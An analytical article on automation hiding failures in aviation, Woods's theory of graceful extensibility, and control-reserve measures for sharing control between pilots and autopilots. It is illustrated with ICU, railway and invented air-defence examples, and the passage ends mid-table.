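The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the way of flying had no effect. The researchers set the threshold for significance at 0.05. The p-value for the engine result is far above that, and the one for the icing result is just above it. The paper calls the icing result "marginally significant", a label it applies to any p-value below 0.06.

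With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference.

Hand position seems to have made a bigger difference. Of the 13 pilots who rested their hands on the column while the autopilot flew the icing scenario, two didn't notice the problem until the stall, compared with six of the other seven. Pilots with their hands on the column detected the icing 23 seconds sooner on average (p = 0.008). In terms of the numerical example, they could feel the controller's effort. However, the researchers didn't tell pilots where to put their hands, so those who held the column may simply have been more watchful.

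Pilots in the experiment took just as long to notice the engine failure with the autopilot on as they did flying manually, which doesn't support the simple view that autopilots hide trouble and manual flying reveals it. With the autopilot on, 13 pilots first spotted the failure on the engine gauge, five from falling airspeed and two from the aircraft's movement. Thirteen had their hands on the column, but nobody named the column's movement as the first clue. A gauge that measures the disturbance directly can apparently make up for what the autopilot conceals. The researchers suggest that the autopilot may even have helped by leaving pilots more attention for their instruments.

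People can also hide a problem from themselves by compensating for it. The two pilots who noticed the icing only at the stall while flying by hand had apparently been correcting for it, as the autopilot would have, without realising they were doing so.

Pilots who noticed the problem did not always understand it. Only six suggested ice as the cause, while others blamed a jammed elevator, a fault in the trim (the setting that holds the nose steady) or shifted cargo. A pilot with the wrong explanation may choose the wrong remedy, even if the warning comes early.

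The paper concludes that manual flying improves detection of such faults, a stronger claim than its figures support. There is better evidence that feeling the autopilot's effort helps, but it comes from one fault, 20 people and an aircraft that most of them did not normally fly. They were probably also more alert than on an ordinary flight. Jet airliners would have given alerts that the simulator left out. But newer aircraft increasingly have electronic controls that stay still when the autopilot steers, so a pilot with a hand on the control would feel nothing.

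### When automation hides other automation

An airliner has many automatic systems, and one can compensate for another. In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), Michael Rayo, a colleague of Woods at Ohio State, and his co-authors studied this by re-analyzing eighteen aviation accidents and incidents. They traced how mismatches between the crew, the machines and the actual situation developed, and how the people involved resolved them. Woods lists their findings in a set of slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025).

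One finding is that automated systems can hide the misbehaviour or wrong settings of other automated systems. Another is that when one system compensates for another, it can put the aircraft in an unusual state from which the crew find it even harder to recover.

The crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009 shows how compensation can hide an approaching failure. A faulty radio altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut the engines to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot raised the nose to hold the glide path, so the aircraft stayed where the crew expected it to be while losing the speed it needed to fly. Each system was doing its own task, but the autopilot's corrections made the throttle's error harder to see. The crew reacted when the stall warning sounded, but by then the aircraft was too low to recover, and nine people died.

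Rayo and colleagues also found that crews who have trouble managing and changing the automation's settings can end up with "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control". The numerical example shows why these occur together. A late transfer gives the disturbance longer to grow, so the person must take over a larger correction, and the change is abrupt because the controller had been cancelling nearly all of the disturbance. On Flight 006, the captain took over after the autopilot had been at its limit for about a minute. US rules require a warning once an autopilot has disconnected, but by then the pilot already has to correct the disturbance.

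Other findings on the list give reasons against simply adding more alarms. Systems meant to catch failures can miss them, which delays the crew's diagnosis, or raise false alerts that prompt the wrong action. Too many alerts at once can hide the important one. A reserve alarm would be another such system, and the crew would have to judge when to trust it.

The eighteen cases show that automation can misbehave in different ways, but not how often it does. A study of accidents and incidents also leaves out the ordinary flights on which an autopilot successfully compensates for a gust or a weak engine, and those successes are why airlines use autopilots. The analysis also found that crews played a central part in resolving misbehaviour by changing which systems were running, which agrees with Woods's older claim that people make up for brittle machines.

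### Silent and visible decompensation

Decompensation is *silent* when the people who could act on the loss of remaining capacity cannot see it, and *visible* when the system shows it to them. These are not standard terms. The disturbance and the limit may be the same in both cases, but visible decompensation gives people more time to reduce the load, bring in help or take over while the task is still manageable.

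In the icing scenario, the pilot had almost no warning unless he had a hand on the column and could feel it move. Flight 006 falls somewhere in between. The wheel showed how much control the autopilot was applying, but no display compared this with the 22.9-degree limit, so the captain would have needed to know that figure and think of it while dealing with the engine. An indicator showing how much of its available wheel movement the autopilot had used would have spared him the calculation. It would have read about 87 per cent at 10:13:10, some 33 seconds before the wheel reached the limit. The warning would have been short, but the aircraft was still in a slight left bank at the time.

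In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) recommends that cockpit automation show the crew its current targets, what limits its ability to reach them, whether it is approaching an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene. The last two matter because a display of remaining capacity, like a reserve alarm set to the wrong limit, would do harm if it relied on a faulty sensor, and it would do little good if the pilot didn't know how to respond.

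Decompensation can also go unnoticed when people do the compensating. Suppose the crew of the invented air-defence battery can check at most four suspicious airliners a minute by telephone. On the first night one arrives each minute, and the rate rises by half an airliner a minute each night. The crew reach saturation on the seventh night, at four a minute, but they still check every airliner, so the commander's report for that night reads the same as for the first. On the eighth night, one airliner goes unchecked every two minutes.

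If the crew had logged how many checks they made each minute, the commander could have seen on the fifth night that only a quarter of their capacity remained. That would have left three nights to borrow more people or have air-traffic control clear the route. The log would have to include postponed work, because the crew might otherwise keep up with the early raids by skipping radar maintenance and appear to have more spare capacity than they did. The enemy also controls how quickly the raids grow. If they went from two aircraft a minute to eight in a single night, the log would still show half the crew's capacity unused the evening before.

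## The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility is about how people and organisations find more capacity when they need it. A crew whose workload quadruples overnight has to do this, and a log of its remaining capacity can't help. Woods wanted to explain why some people and organisations keep adapting through repeated changes, while others adapt well once and then fail when conditions change again.

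The theory consists of ten statements that Woods calls *proto-theorems*. He bases them on the assumptions that resources are always finite and that change never stops. According to the blog post *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), both assumptions sound banal, yet system designers often fail to account for them. For example, the designers of the invented air-defence battery gave the computer four fixed classes, although they would surely have agreed that enemies change their tactics.

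### Units, capacity and saturation

In Woods's theory, a *unit of adaptive behaviour* is anything that adjusts its behaviour to events in pursuit of goals. It can be a cell, a person, a team or a company, and units can contain other units, as a brigade contains crews. A unit also experiences the consequences of meeting or missing its goals. The battery's computer may not qualify, because nothing happens to it when a drone gets through. The crew and their equipment together fit the definition better.

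In his 2019 slides, Woods defines adaptive capacity as the potential to adjust activities to future changes. Because it is a potential, it has to exist before the event that requires it. Woods (2018), writing for risk managers, says this ability can grow or shrink as challenges arise, and can also become stuck. Capacity for manoeuvre is the part of adaptive capacity that current demands have not used.

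The *risk of saturation* also depends on future demand. With two of its four checks a minute to spare, the battery's crew can easily handle one more aircraft a minute, but not six more. Woods gives no formula for this comparison, but in 2019 he called the risk the inverse of remaining capacity, given the demand. Estimating the risk therefore requires a forecast of demand.

### Managing the risk of saturation

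Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, reproduce all ten statements in Woods's three groups. In plain words, the first group is:

1. Every unit's capacity to adapt has limits.
2. Events will occur outside those limits, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle.
3. Every unit therefore needs some way to extend its capacity when demands threaten to exhaust it.

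Because resources are finite, every unit has limits, as long as responding to events uses resources. It does not strictly follow that events will occur outside those limits, because change can go on forever within a fixed range. A heating system that can cope with any outdoor temperature between −20 and 40 degrees may never meet anything worse, although the temperature changes every hour. Woods must also assume that change is varied enough, or that the unit lasts long enough, for some event to fall outside the limits. This assumption seems safe for a hospital over several decades, and safer for a weapon whose opponents are looking for its limits.

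A unit's need to extend its capacity depends on whether it has to survive. A cheap decoy can be brittle without much harm, because its owner can replace it. The force that uses such decoys still needs to extend its own capacity, since it must be able to respond when they stop working. Woods links extensibility to survival in his lecture abstract for the IEEE Control Systems Society, which contains the phrase "viability requires extensibility".

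Woods attaches more specific claims to these statements. One is that a unit has to work harder to stay in control as its remaining capacity shrinks. Another is that performance near the limits is distinct from performance far inside them, so a good record in ordinary conditions does not reduce the risk near the limits. Neither claim follows from the two assumptions, but researchers could test both against data. Decompensation is the failure that belongs to this group.

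### Networks of adaptive units

The second group concerns units that depend on one another:

4. No single unit can extend itself far enough alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighbouring units can increase or reduce each other's capacity to manage the risk of saturation.
6. As units pursue their own goals, they change the pressures on their neighbours, which then look for a better compromise among goals of their own.

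The argument for coordination is that a unit extends its range by drawing on reserves, which are also finite. Eventually an event will exceed even the extended range, and any further help will have to come from outside the unit. That help may still not be enough, because a network is itself a larger unit with finite resources. Whether it is enough depends largely on whether neighbouring units have capacity to spare at that moment.

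Suppose three battery crews can each check four suspicious aircraft a minute. On any night, each crew independently has a 90 per cent chance of facing two a minute and a 10 per cent chance of facing eight. If they work separately, at least one crew is overloaded on 27 per cent of nights. If they share the work, they can check 12 a minute between them, just enough for one busy crew and two quiet ones. The pool is overloaded only when two or more crews are busy, which happens on 2.8 per cent of nights. But if the enemy always raids all three on the same nights, the pool faces 24 aircraft a minute on 10 per cent of nights, and all three crews are overloaded whether or not they share the work.

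The other two statements in this group are observations about networks rather than deductions from Woods's two assumptions. Finite resources make it likely that units will share staff, money or airspace, and units that share things affect each other, but a world of isolated units would satisfy both assumptions.

Networks also have their own way of failing, which Woods and Branlat call *working at cross-purposes*. Each group pursues its own goal in a way that makes another group's task harder, so locally sensible behaviour does damage overall. Woods's examples from urban firefighting include crews with opposing hoses, where one crew's water increases the danger to the other, and actions that cut off an escape route. Telling each crew to try harder would make this worse. Woods recommends developing the skill to synchronise work across roles and levels of command, which for firefighters might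 mean having one officer who can see both sides of the building. A battery that borrows checkers from a neighbour needs similar oversight, because the neighbour may be the next target.

### Outmanoeuvring constraints

Woods's last group concerns limits on how units invest in capacity and how well they understand it:

7. Performance near saturation differs from performance far from it, so a unit needs both *base* and *extended* capacity, and each constrains the other.
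8. Every unit has a particular place in the network, and no place is best for everything.
9. Any viewpoint reveals some things and hides others, but units can overcome this by comparing several.
10. A unit's picture of its own capacity, and of other units' capacity, will be partly wrong, so it has to keep correcting it.

The trade-off between base and extended capacity arises because what counts as improvement depends on how close a unit is to saturation. A manager improves a unit far from saturation by getting the same results from fewer resources, and one near saturation by getting more results from the resources at hand.

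A control centre might have ten people who can each make one check a minute, and an ordinary demand of eight checks a minute. They spend a tenth of their time practising with air-traffic control how to close a civil route quickly, which leaves an average of nine checks a minute, still enough to meet demand. A manager then removes two people. The remaining eight can meet ordinary demand if they do nothing else, and checks per person rise from 0.8 to 1.0 a minute. But practice would cut their average to 7.2, below ordinary demand, so the manager cancels it. When a raid brings 16 suspicious aircraft a minute, the centre has two fewer people and has lost the skill in closing civil routes quickly that might have reduced the load.

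Finite resources force this trade-off only when both kinds of capacity compete for the same resources and nobody is wasting any. A badly run centre could improve both at once, and a better radio might help on both quiet and busy nights. Woods's unqualified claim in the slides that graceful extensibility "trades off with optimality" therefore does not follow from finite resources alone, although it describes a common pressure on managers.

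The statements about place and viewpoint follow loosely from finite resources, because no unit can observe everything. Woods's assumptions do not support his further claim that comparing viewpoints overcomes this problem, since several observers may share a blind spot.

Woods has a better argument that units will misjudge their capacity. People base their view of a unit on its past, and continuing change makes that view out of date unless someone corrects it. He also claims that units tend to underestimate demands and overestimate their base capacity. This does not follow from his assumptions. It is a claim about how people and organisations behave, and it could be false.

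A unit that stops correcting its model may suffer the third failure that Woods and Branlat describe, *getting stuck in outdated behaviour*. The unit keeps using methods that once worked even as evidence against them accumulates. Woods's main example is the space shuttle Columbia. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers under pressure to keep to schedule discounted signs of danger. Woods recommends the skill of "proactive learning", which means revising the model before a failure forces the change.

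### Being "bumpable" in intensive care

Some of the evidence behind these ideas comes from hospitals. *Being Bumpable* (2006), a study by the physician and safety researcher Richard Cook, examines how intensive-care staff work when their beds are full or nearly full. It appeared in a book by Woods and Hollnagel. A "bumpable" patient is one staff could move elsewhere if somebody sicker needed the bed. The choice can be hard, because it may mean discharging a patient who hasn't fully recovered in order to admit another who needs care.

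Two invented units show how this fits the theory. Each has 12 beds and 11 patients, so occupancy is 92 per cent in both. In the first unit, the doctor in charge of beds judges that three patients could move to wards that have room for them. In the second, nobody could safely leave. The first unit therefore has room for four new patients and the second for only one, a difference that occupancy doesn't measure. When two people arrive from a car crash, the first unit admits both by moving one patient, but the second can admit only one.

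Keeping track of who could move also takes work. Someone has to know how each patient is doing, which ward beds are free and which operations will soon need a bed. This information becomes essential only as the unit fills, when the staff are busiest. This fits Woods's claim that effort rises as remaining capacity falls.

Each transfer also uses a bed and nursing time on another ward. Woods cites a second hospital study, by Stephens and colleagues (2015), on "boarding", in which admitted patients wait in the emergency department because no ward bed is available. A ward that delays new arrivals protects its own staff but leaves the emergency department with less room for the next ambulance, so the two can work at cross-purposes even when everyone acts responsibly.

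Woods and Hollnagel explain why researchers look for such moments. Practitioners often don't think their own adaptations are worth mentioning, and what they say they do differs from what observers see. The adaptations are easier to observe near the margins of practice, when staff time or attention is about to run out. But because researchers select occasions when people stretch, their cases can't show how often stretching is necessary or how often it fails unnoticed. For example, a patient who was moved to the ward too soon may get worse there.

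Such cases also can't show that graceful extensibility saves lives. To show that, researchers would have to compare units with similar patients and occupancy but different abilities to make room, and record those abilities before they knew the outcomes. Most larger studies use simpler measures. According to the medical article *ICU Capacity Strain*, researchers often count free or occupied beds because the numbers are easy to collect. These counts don't measure how ill the patients are or the extra work that a new admission usually brings, and no single variable captures everything that strains an intensive-care unit.

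*The impact of intensive care strain on patients' outcomes* (2025) used data from many countries on the busiest days in intensive-care units during two periods of the COVID-19 pandemic. It built on earlier evidence that linked strain to higher mortality. That link supports Woods's view that saturation is dangerous, but it doesn't test his claim about what protects a unit from saturation. The study also noted that little data existed on ways to relieve strain, such as special teams for medical procedures, or on the effects of using nurses without intensive-care training. Borrowing such nurses is a form of extended capacity, and to test the theory, researchers would need to find out whether measures like this help patients.

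### A test on a failed train service

Moerman and colleagues describe their study as a first attempt to test the whole theory. Their case was the Fyra V250, a high-speed train that Dutch and Belgian railways ordered for the line between Amsterdam and Brussels. The contractor delivered the trains five years late. Service began on 9 December 2012, and the operators withdrew every train on 17 January 2013, after ice had caused one to lose a base plate and others had suffered repeated faults. The railways had cancelled the existing service on the route and had no adequate fallback.

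Woods would predict much of what happened in this case. The railways had bought the trains under a "turnkey" contract, which made the contractor responsible for design and construction and left the buyers little chance to spot problems early. The contractor did not share everything it knew about defects. The Dutch government, as sole shareholder of the national railway, wanted both a high financial return and very punctual trains.

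The researchers broke the ten statements into 24 smaller patterns and searched for them in reports, internal memos, videos and a parliamentary inquiry. They extracted 176 relevant items from these sources and judged that 21 of the 24 patterns matched the case.

This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers knew the project had failed, they did not compare the theory with any rival, and one person did all the coding, which they acknowledge could have introduced confirmation bias. Some of the patterns would also fit almost any large project, since introducing any new train probably involves surprises and conflicting goals.

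They also judged at least one match generously. They marked as "observed" the claim that being in control means managing the risk of saturation, but they explained in their notes that they had found traditional risk management, which did not reflect Woods's concept.

Moerman and colleagues did not find three of the patterns. Nobody in the project seemed to think in terms of capacity for manoeuvre, or to treat risk as a function of how much of it remained, and the case provided no evidence for the distinction between base and extended capacity. These absences matter more than their number suggests because the three patterns are among the most distinctive parts of the theory, whereas many of the 21 matches were ideas that other theories of organisations share. The researchers explain the first absence by noting that capacity for manoeuvre "currently lacks measurability". They nevertheless advise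 organisations to adopt it as a performance indicator, which would require a way to measure it.

None of this refutes Woods. A project can run out of capacity even if nobody on it uses his terms, and managers who ignored their reserve would be more likely to exhaust it. But a single failed project cannot test the theory if both the presence and the absence of a practice can count as evidence for it.

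### Are the statements testable?

The ten statements vary in how testable they are. The claims that every unit has limits and that every viewpoint is partial are nearly true by definition, so observations are unlikely to overturn them, though they can still be useful reminders. The claims that effort rises near saturation and that units overestimate themselves are more informative because they could be wrong.

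In his slides, Woods calls the theory the "first comprehensive / formal account" of how human adaptive systems succeed and fail, and says it can predict the unexpected effects of proposed changes. A formal account would normally define its quantities and the rules for combining them, but Woods states his almost entirely in words. The name "proto-theorem" is more modest, and Woods has called for further empirical testing. Control engineers have begun to express parts of the theory as equations.

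Woods also set a standard that the theory only partly meets. The blog post *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021) reports his six requirements for any theory of sustained adaptability. The fourth is that it should offer a positive means for a unit at any scale to adjust how it adapts. Under the ten statements, a unit needs such a means and will be affected by its neighbours, but they don't specify which reserves to hold, how large they should be, or when to ask for help. According to Woods's firefighting research, which is more definite about when to ask, a commander who waits to request more crews until the need is certain has waited too long.

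A fair test of the theory would start with a prediction. For example, the theory implies that hospitals that cut spare staff while maintaining ordinary service will perform worse in the next surge than similar hospitals that made no cuts. If many hospitals that made the cuts performed just as well, and no other reserve had replaced the staff, the claimed trade-off would be doubtful.

"Surprise" is harder to test because Woods defines it by the limits of the unit's model. If investigators decide what those limits were only after a failure, they can call any failure a surprise, and the claim that surprise causes brittle failures cannot be proved wrong. They can avoid this problem when the model was written down beforehand. The battery's four classes are on record, so anyone can confirm that they did not include a drone flying like an airliner. A hospital's model is harder to check because it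 is spread across the habits and expectations of hundreds of people.

Information theory measures a different kind of surprise. An event's surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a model assigned to it in advance. If the battery's planners expect a missile salvo on one night in ten years, p is about 1/3,650 and the surprise is about 12 bits. The planners' model didn't include the drones. If the drones' probability is treated as zero, the surprise is infinite, as it is for every other event outside the model, whether trivial or disastrous.

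Moerman and colleagues sorted surprises by who had to respond, which gives at least a rough order:

| Kind of event | Example from the railway |
| --- | --- |
| Near a unit's limits | Daily disruptions that the operator handled with standard scripts |
| Outside its limits, but within reach if it extends itself | A need for additional train drivers |
| Beyond what it can handle without another unit | Track failures that required the infrastructure manager |
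| Outside the limits of the whole project | Changes in political agreements or in signalling law |

Such a scale doesn't show how likely an event is or how much harm it will do. It also requires investigators to know each unit's limits, which Woods considers uncertain and often misjudged. But a military planner could apply it in an exercise by recording how far up the chain of command each surprise had to go before someone could handle it.

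### Leveson and other critics

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-edited a founding book of resilience engineering with Woods and Hollnagel in 2006 and has since become a prominent critic of ideas associated with the field. She mainly criticizes Hollnagel's *Safety-II*, the view that safety means making as many things as possible go right. He contrasts it with *Safety-I*, which he describes as reacting to things that go wrong. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson objected that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years, which is to try to prevent accidents before any occur.

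She developed the criticism for healthcare in *Safety-III* (2026). She argues that phrases such as "go right" are too vague for engineering, because a chemical plant can meet its production quota while poisoning its surroundings. She also considers it foolish to rely on learning from success. A long run without accidents makes people more confident even though the risk may not have changed, and that confidence can increase the risk.

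Neither argument applies directly to Woods's theory. He doesn't define graceful extensibility as things going right, and he studies organisations that lost it as well as ones that built it up. He also agrees that a good record can mislead. The complaint about vague terms does partly apply, because engineers can't set a requirement for a concept such as capacity for manoeuvre until it has a unit of measurement.

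In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) criticises a wider movement he calls the "New-View", in which he includes resilience engineering, Safety-II and two related schools. The grouping makes sense for safety managers who encounter these schools together, but an objection to the whole group may not apply to a particular claim about saturation.

A deeper disagreement is over how far safety should depend on people adapting. According to another blog post, *safe by design* (2020), Leveson believes that relying on adaptation is itself dangerous, and that engineers who do so have not done their job of controlling hazards. Many resilience engineers reply that this dependence is unavoidable because every design is incomplete, and that people notice adaptation mainly when it contributes to an accident. Leveson's 2026 paper takes a less stark position, calling for systems that let people be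 flexible and handle unexpected events.

Because Leveson's method starts from hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to a loss, it also lets designers guard against a state without foreseeing everything that might cause it. The reply tends to understate this advantage. For example, the battery's engineers could catch the drones, even if nobody had foreseen them, by treating any aircraft that leaves its route within 40 kilometres of the base as a hazard and alerting the crew, whatever label the computer had given it.

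But the same rule would also flag airliners avoiding a storm, and the crew can still check only four aircraft a minute. On a stormy night they would need to borrow people or change their priorities, as Woods expects. He agrees with Leveson that this can't be left to chance, since the ability to stretch has to be in place beforehand. Someone would have to give the crew the authority, contacts and practice to do this before the storm.

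## Measuring the reserve a system has left

The researchers who studied the Fyra trains found that nobody was tracking capacity for manoeuvre, partly, they said, because it was hard to measure. Control engineers have a measure for a much simpler system, the actuators that move an aircraft's control surfaces. An actuator's effort has a limit, so its remaining capacity is the difference between that limit and its current effort.

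*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) uses this distance to determine how a person and an autopilot should share control, and reports simulator tests of two arrangements. Anuradha Annaswamy, a control engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had developed both arrangements with Woods and other colleagues, so the tests are not an independent check on Woods's ideas.

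### The formula

For each actuator, the reserve at a given moment is

c = 1 − |u| / u_max,

where u is the control input and u_max is the largest input the actuator can deliver. An idle actuator has a reserve of 1 and a saturated one has a reserve of 0. If u_max is 3 and the autopilot is applying 2.4, then c = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The researchers also marked off the last quarter of the range, from 2.25 to 3, as a buffer that the autopilot should avoid using up. A reserve of 0.2 is already inside it, because the buffer starts where c falls to 0.25. On China Airlines Flight 006, the same formula gives a reserve of about 0.69 at 10:12:30 and about 0.13 forty seconds later.

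An aircraft has several actuators, so the researchers take the smallest reserve among them at each moment. They score a whole flight by taking the root mean square of that value from the start of the trouble to the end of the run, then dividing it by the reserve they want to keep. According to the paper, a score of 1 means the inputs are at the edge of the buffer, a higher score means more room, and 0 means full saturation. If the reserve they want to keep is 0.25, a steady reserve of 0.2 scores 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. The printed formula differs slightly because it divides a fraction by a quantity in actuator units.

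The root mean square gives extra weight to large values, which suits errors but not a reserve, where small values are the dangerous ones. A controller that holds c at 0.5 throughout never runs out of capacity and scores 2. One that spends half its time idle and half fully saturated scores 2.8, although it repeatedly runs out. Anyone using the score should also record the lowest reserve and the time spent at zero.

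### Relaxing the goal

People who are short of capacity often settle for less. A pilot with damaged controls may accept a slower climb in order to keep some control for the next gust. Eraslan and colleagues call this *graceful command degradation* and measure it as

GCD = rms(x_m − r₀) / rms(r₀),

where rms is the root mean square, r₀ is the original command and x_m is the behaviour the autopilot now aims for. If the command is a steady climb of 10 metres a second and the autopilot aims for 9, GCD is 0.1.

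A parameter called μ sets how much of the goal to trade for reserve. While the input that the autopilot calculates stays below the buffer, the autopilot applies it unchanged. Once the calculated input passes the buffer's lower edge, the autopilot applies a weighted average of the two:

applied input = (calculated input + μ × buffer edge) / (1 + μ).

Suppose the calculated input is 2.85 and the buffer starts at 2.25.

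| μ | Applied input | Reserve c | Input given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.85 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 2.31 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

With less input, the aircraft cannot follow the original command as closely, so the autopilot relaxes its target to match. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in μ. Raising μ from 0 to 1 adds 0.10 to the reserve, while raising it from 3 to 9 adds only 0.03. The researchers leave the choice of μ to the pilot because someone has to judge how much of the command can be given up.

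### When should a person take over?

In the first experiment, 15 people with an average age of 23, one of them a pilot, sat at a laptop with a joystick. The task was to keep a blue ball, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a moving orange circle. An autopilot did this at first. Then the simulated aircraft abruptly became more sluggish and began to respond 0.2 seconds late, and a sound signaled the person to take over.

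Each person flew with three timings of the sound. It came immediately after the change, 5.5 seconds late, or after 1.1 seconds, when a trigger based on reserve would have fired. Three people also flew a milder version, in which the late sound came after 10 seconds and the reserve-based one after 6.2 seconds.

| Handover | Tracking error, harsh | Abruptness, harsh | Tracking error, mild | Abruptness, mild |
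| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late | 383 | 216 | 259 | 196 |
| Immediate | 354 | 82 | 236 | 209 |
| Triggered by reserve | 348 | 26 | 217 | 203 |
| None (autopilot alone) | 478 | – | 408 | – |

In the harsh case, reserve-triggered handover cut the tracking error by 27 per cent compared with leaving the autopilot in control. The timing of the handover mattered less. Eraslan and colleagues found no significant difference in error between the immediate and reserve-triggered handovers, and the late handover's disadvantage of 35 points is less than twice its standard error, assuming the runs are independent.

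The abruptness scores differ much more, but partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They subtracted the error in the 10 seconds before the change from the error in the 10 seconds after it. With the late sound, people took over about 6.6 seconds after the change, so the score of 216 mostly reflects the autopilot's error. The scores of 82 and 26 are easier to compare because people took over after about one and two seconds, respectively. The extra second seems to have helped, and the researchers conclude that immediate action may not be necessary.

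In the mild case, the advantage largely disappeared. The reserve-triggered handover still had the lowest tracking error, but not significantly lower than the immediate one, and its abruptness score was slightly worse than the late handover's. The researchers suggest that three people may have been too few. Another possible reason is that the trigger took 6.2 seconds to fire, so the handover was almost a late one, although this would not explain why the immediate handover did no better.

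The people in this experiment also never saw the reserve. They responded to a sound that the researchers had timed using a model of a pilot. The result therefore supports a short delay in one simulated task, but it doesn't show that pilots can watch a reserve and choose the right moment.

The abstract of *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* describes a person taking over when capacity drops below a threshold, but in the paper's equations the trigger fires when the reserve changes unusually fast, at about three standard deviations from its average rate. In the harsh case, the average was 0.028 a second and the standard deviation was 0.038. The controller that could cancel ten units lost a fifth of its reserve each minute, which is only about 0.003 a second. With these settings, the trigger would never fire during that decline, even as the reserve reached zero. The trigger could catch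 a sudden fault, but a simple threshold would work better for a slow decompensation like this one.

### Large reserve, poor control

The autopilot flying alone had the largest tracking error in both versions of the experiment. It also had the largest reserve. In the harsh case its reserve scored 8.92, against 6.80 to 7.06 for the flights in which people took over. These scores exceed the paper's stated maximum of 4, so only their order is informative. Eraslan and colleagues explain that the autopilot was not using its actuators effectively. Similarly, a driver who fails to turn on a bend has plenty of steering left.

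A reserve is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the error. If the error is small but the reserve is shrinking, the system may be in the first stage of decompensation. A large error despite ample reserve suggests that the controller is using the wrong model, in which case more capacity would not help.

This also weakens one of the paper's arguments for the reserve-triggered handover, which is that it left slightly more reserve than the other two timings. By that standard, the failing autopilot was better than all three handovers, because it left the most reserve.

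### Advising an autopilot on an F-16

In the second experiment, ten of the same people advised an autopilot that stayed in control of a simulated F-16. Damage cut the effectiveness of the aircraft's actuators to 20 per cent of normal and later to 15 per cent. A screen showed the participants the reserve, how well the aircraft was following its command, and how far the autopilot had relaxed that command. They used a lever to set μ from 1 to 20.

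*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* compares their results with those of three autopilots working alone: a similar controller with μ fixed at 50; an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings as the aircraft changes; and an "optimal" controller, which minimises a set cost function.

| Arrangement | Reserve score | Command degradation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People set μ, autopilot also gets a damage estimate | 1.21 | 0.25% |
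| People set μ, no damage estimate | 1.16 | 0.25% |
| μ fixed at 50 | 0.81 | 3.4% |
| Adaptive autopilot | 0.92 | – |
| Optimal autopilot | 0.84 | – |

The controller with μ fixed at 50 relaxed its goal about 14 times as far as the people did and still ended with less reserve. Relaxing the goal further evidently doesn't guarantee more capacity, even though a higher μ preserves more capacity at any one moment in the buffer. The people's flights also stayed closer to the target. Their altitude error grew by 0.0036 in the paper's units with both kinds of help and by 0.0051 without the damage estimate, compared with 0.10 when μ was fixed.

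But a fixed value of 50 is a weak comparison, because it lies far outside the range participants could choose from. A fixed value of 10, or a simple rule for changing μ, would have been a fairer test of what people add. The simulation, not the participants, supplied the damage estimate, with a deliberate error. The researchers later reran the flights without the estimate to produce the second row of the table.

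During training, the researchers had also told the participants the best μ for each level of damage, and in the test a sound and a coloured line signalled each fault and its severity. The participants still had to use judgement, since the values for single faults stopped working when two faults combined. But nothing in the test was a surprise in Woods's sense, so it is better evidence of robustness than of graceful extensibility.

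The F-16 case also shows a flaw in the formula, which compares the input with the actuator's nominal limit. Suppose damage has reduced an actuator to 20 per cent effectiveness and the autopilot is using half of the input range. The formula gives a reserve of 0.5, but the remaining input can produce only a tenth of the undamaged actuator's full effect. A display based on c alone would greatly overstate the reserve after damage, when the pilot most needs an accurate figure.

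### A version for power grids

Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, applied the same method to a simulated inverter, a device that converts direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. The inverter lost half its capacity after 100 seconds and a further quarter after 150, and demand rose at 200. An operator set μ to 1.2 after the first loss and to 10 after the second. When demand rose, the voltage stayed within its permitted range, whereas under a conventional fault-tolerant controller it fell below 90 per cent of its nominal value.

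The operator seems to have been simulated, since Dehghani and colleagues report no human participants. The conventional controller received no equivalent of the operator's advice, so the result may be due as much to better information about the damage as to the preserved reserve.

One useful addition is a lower limit for μ. To avoid saturation, it must be at least

(largest calculated input − u_max) / (u_max − buffer edge).

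With the aircraft numbers above and a largest calculated input of 5, the ratio is (5 − 3) / (3 − 2.25), or about 2.7. But the operator has to know the largest input in advance, and the paper shows that its bound on this input rises as the operator's estimate of the damage gets worse. The theorem also states that the input will stay out of the buffer, but the proof shows only that it won't exceed the physical limit.

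The controller gives the operator's report only partial weight and otherwise assumes full capacity. If the operator reports that half the capacity remains and the report has a weight of 0.6, the controller's estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. A lower weight would raise the estimate. This is a sensible correction if the operator exaggerates damage, but if the report is accurate, the estimate includes capacity that no longer exists.

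### Reserve in an air-defence battery

None of these experiments involved weapons, and the subject is unsettled even in other fields. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) describes resiliency as "a poorly-defined characteristic that is difficult to measure." But for some parts of a weapon system, an analyst can compare a limit with the demand on it. The numbers below are invented.

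Suppose the air-defence battery has 16 interceptors and fires two at each target. It destroys the first five targets, and then six more appear.

| Moment | Interceptors left | Targets it can still engage | Targets inbound | Margin | Targets that got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five targets appear | 16 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 0 |
| Five targets engaged | 6 | 3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Six more appear | 6 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 |
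| Three of the six engaged | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

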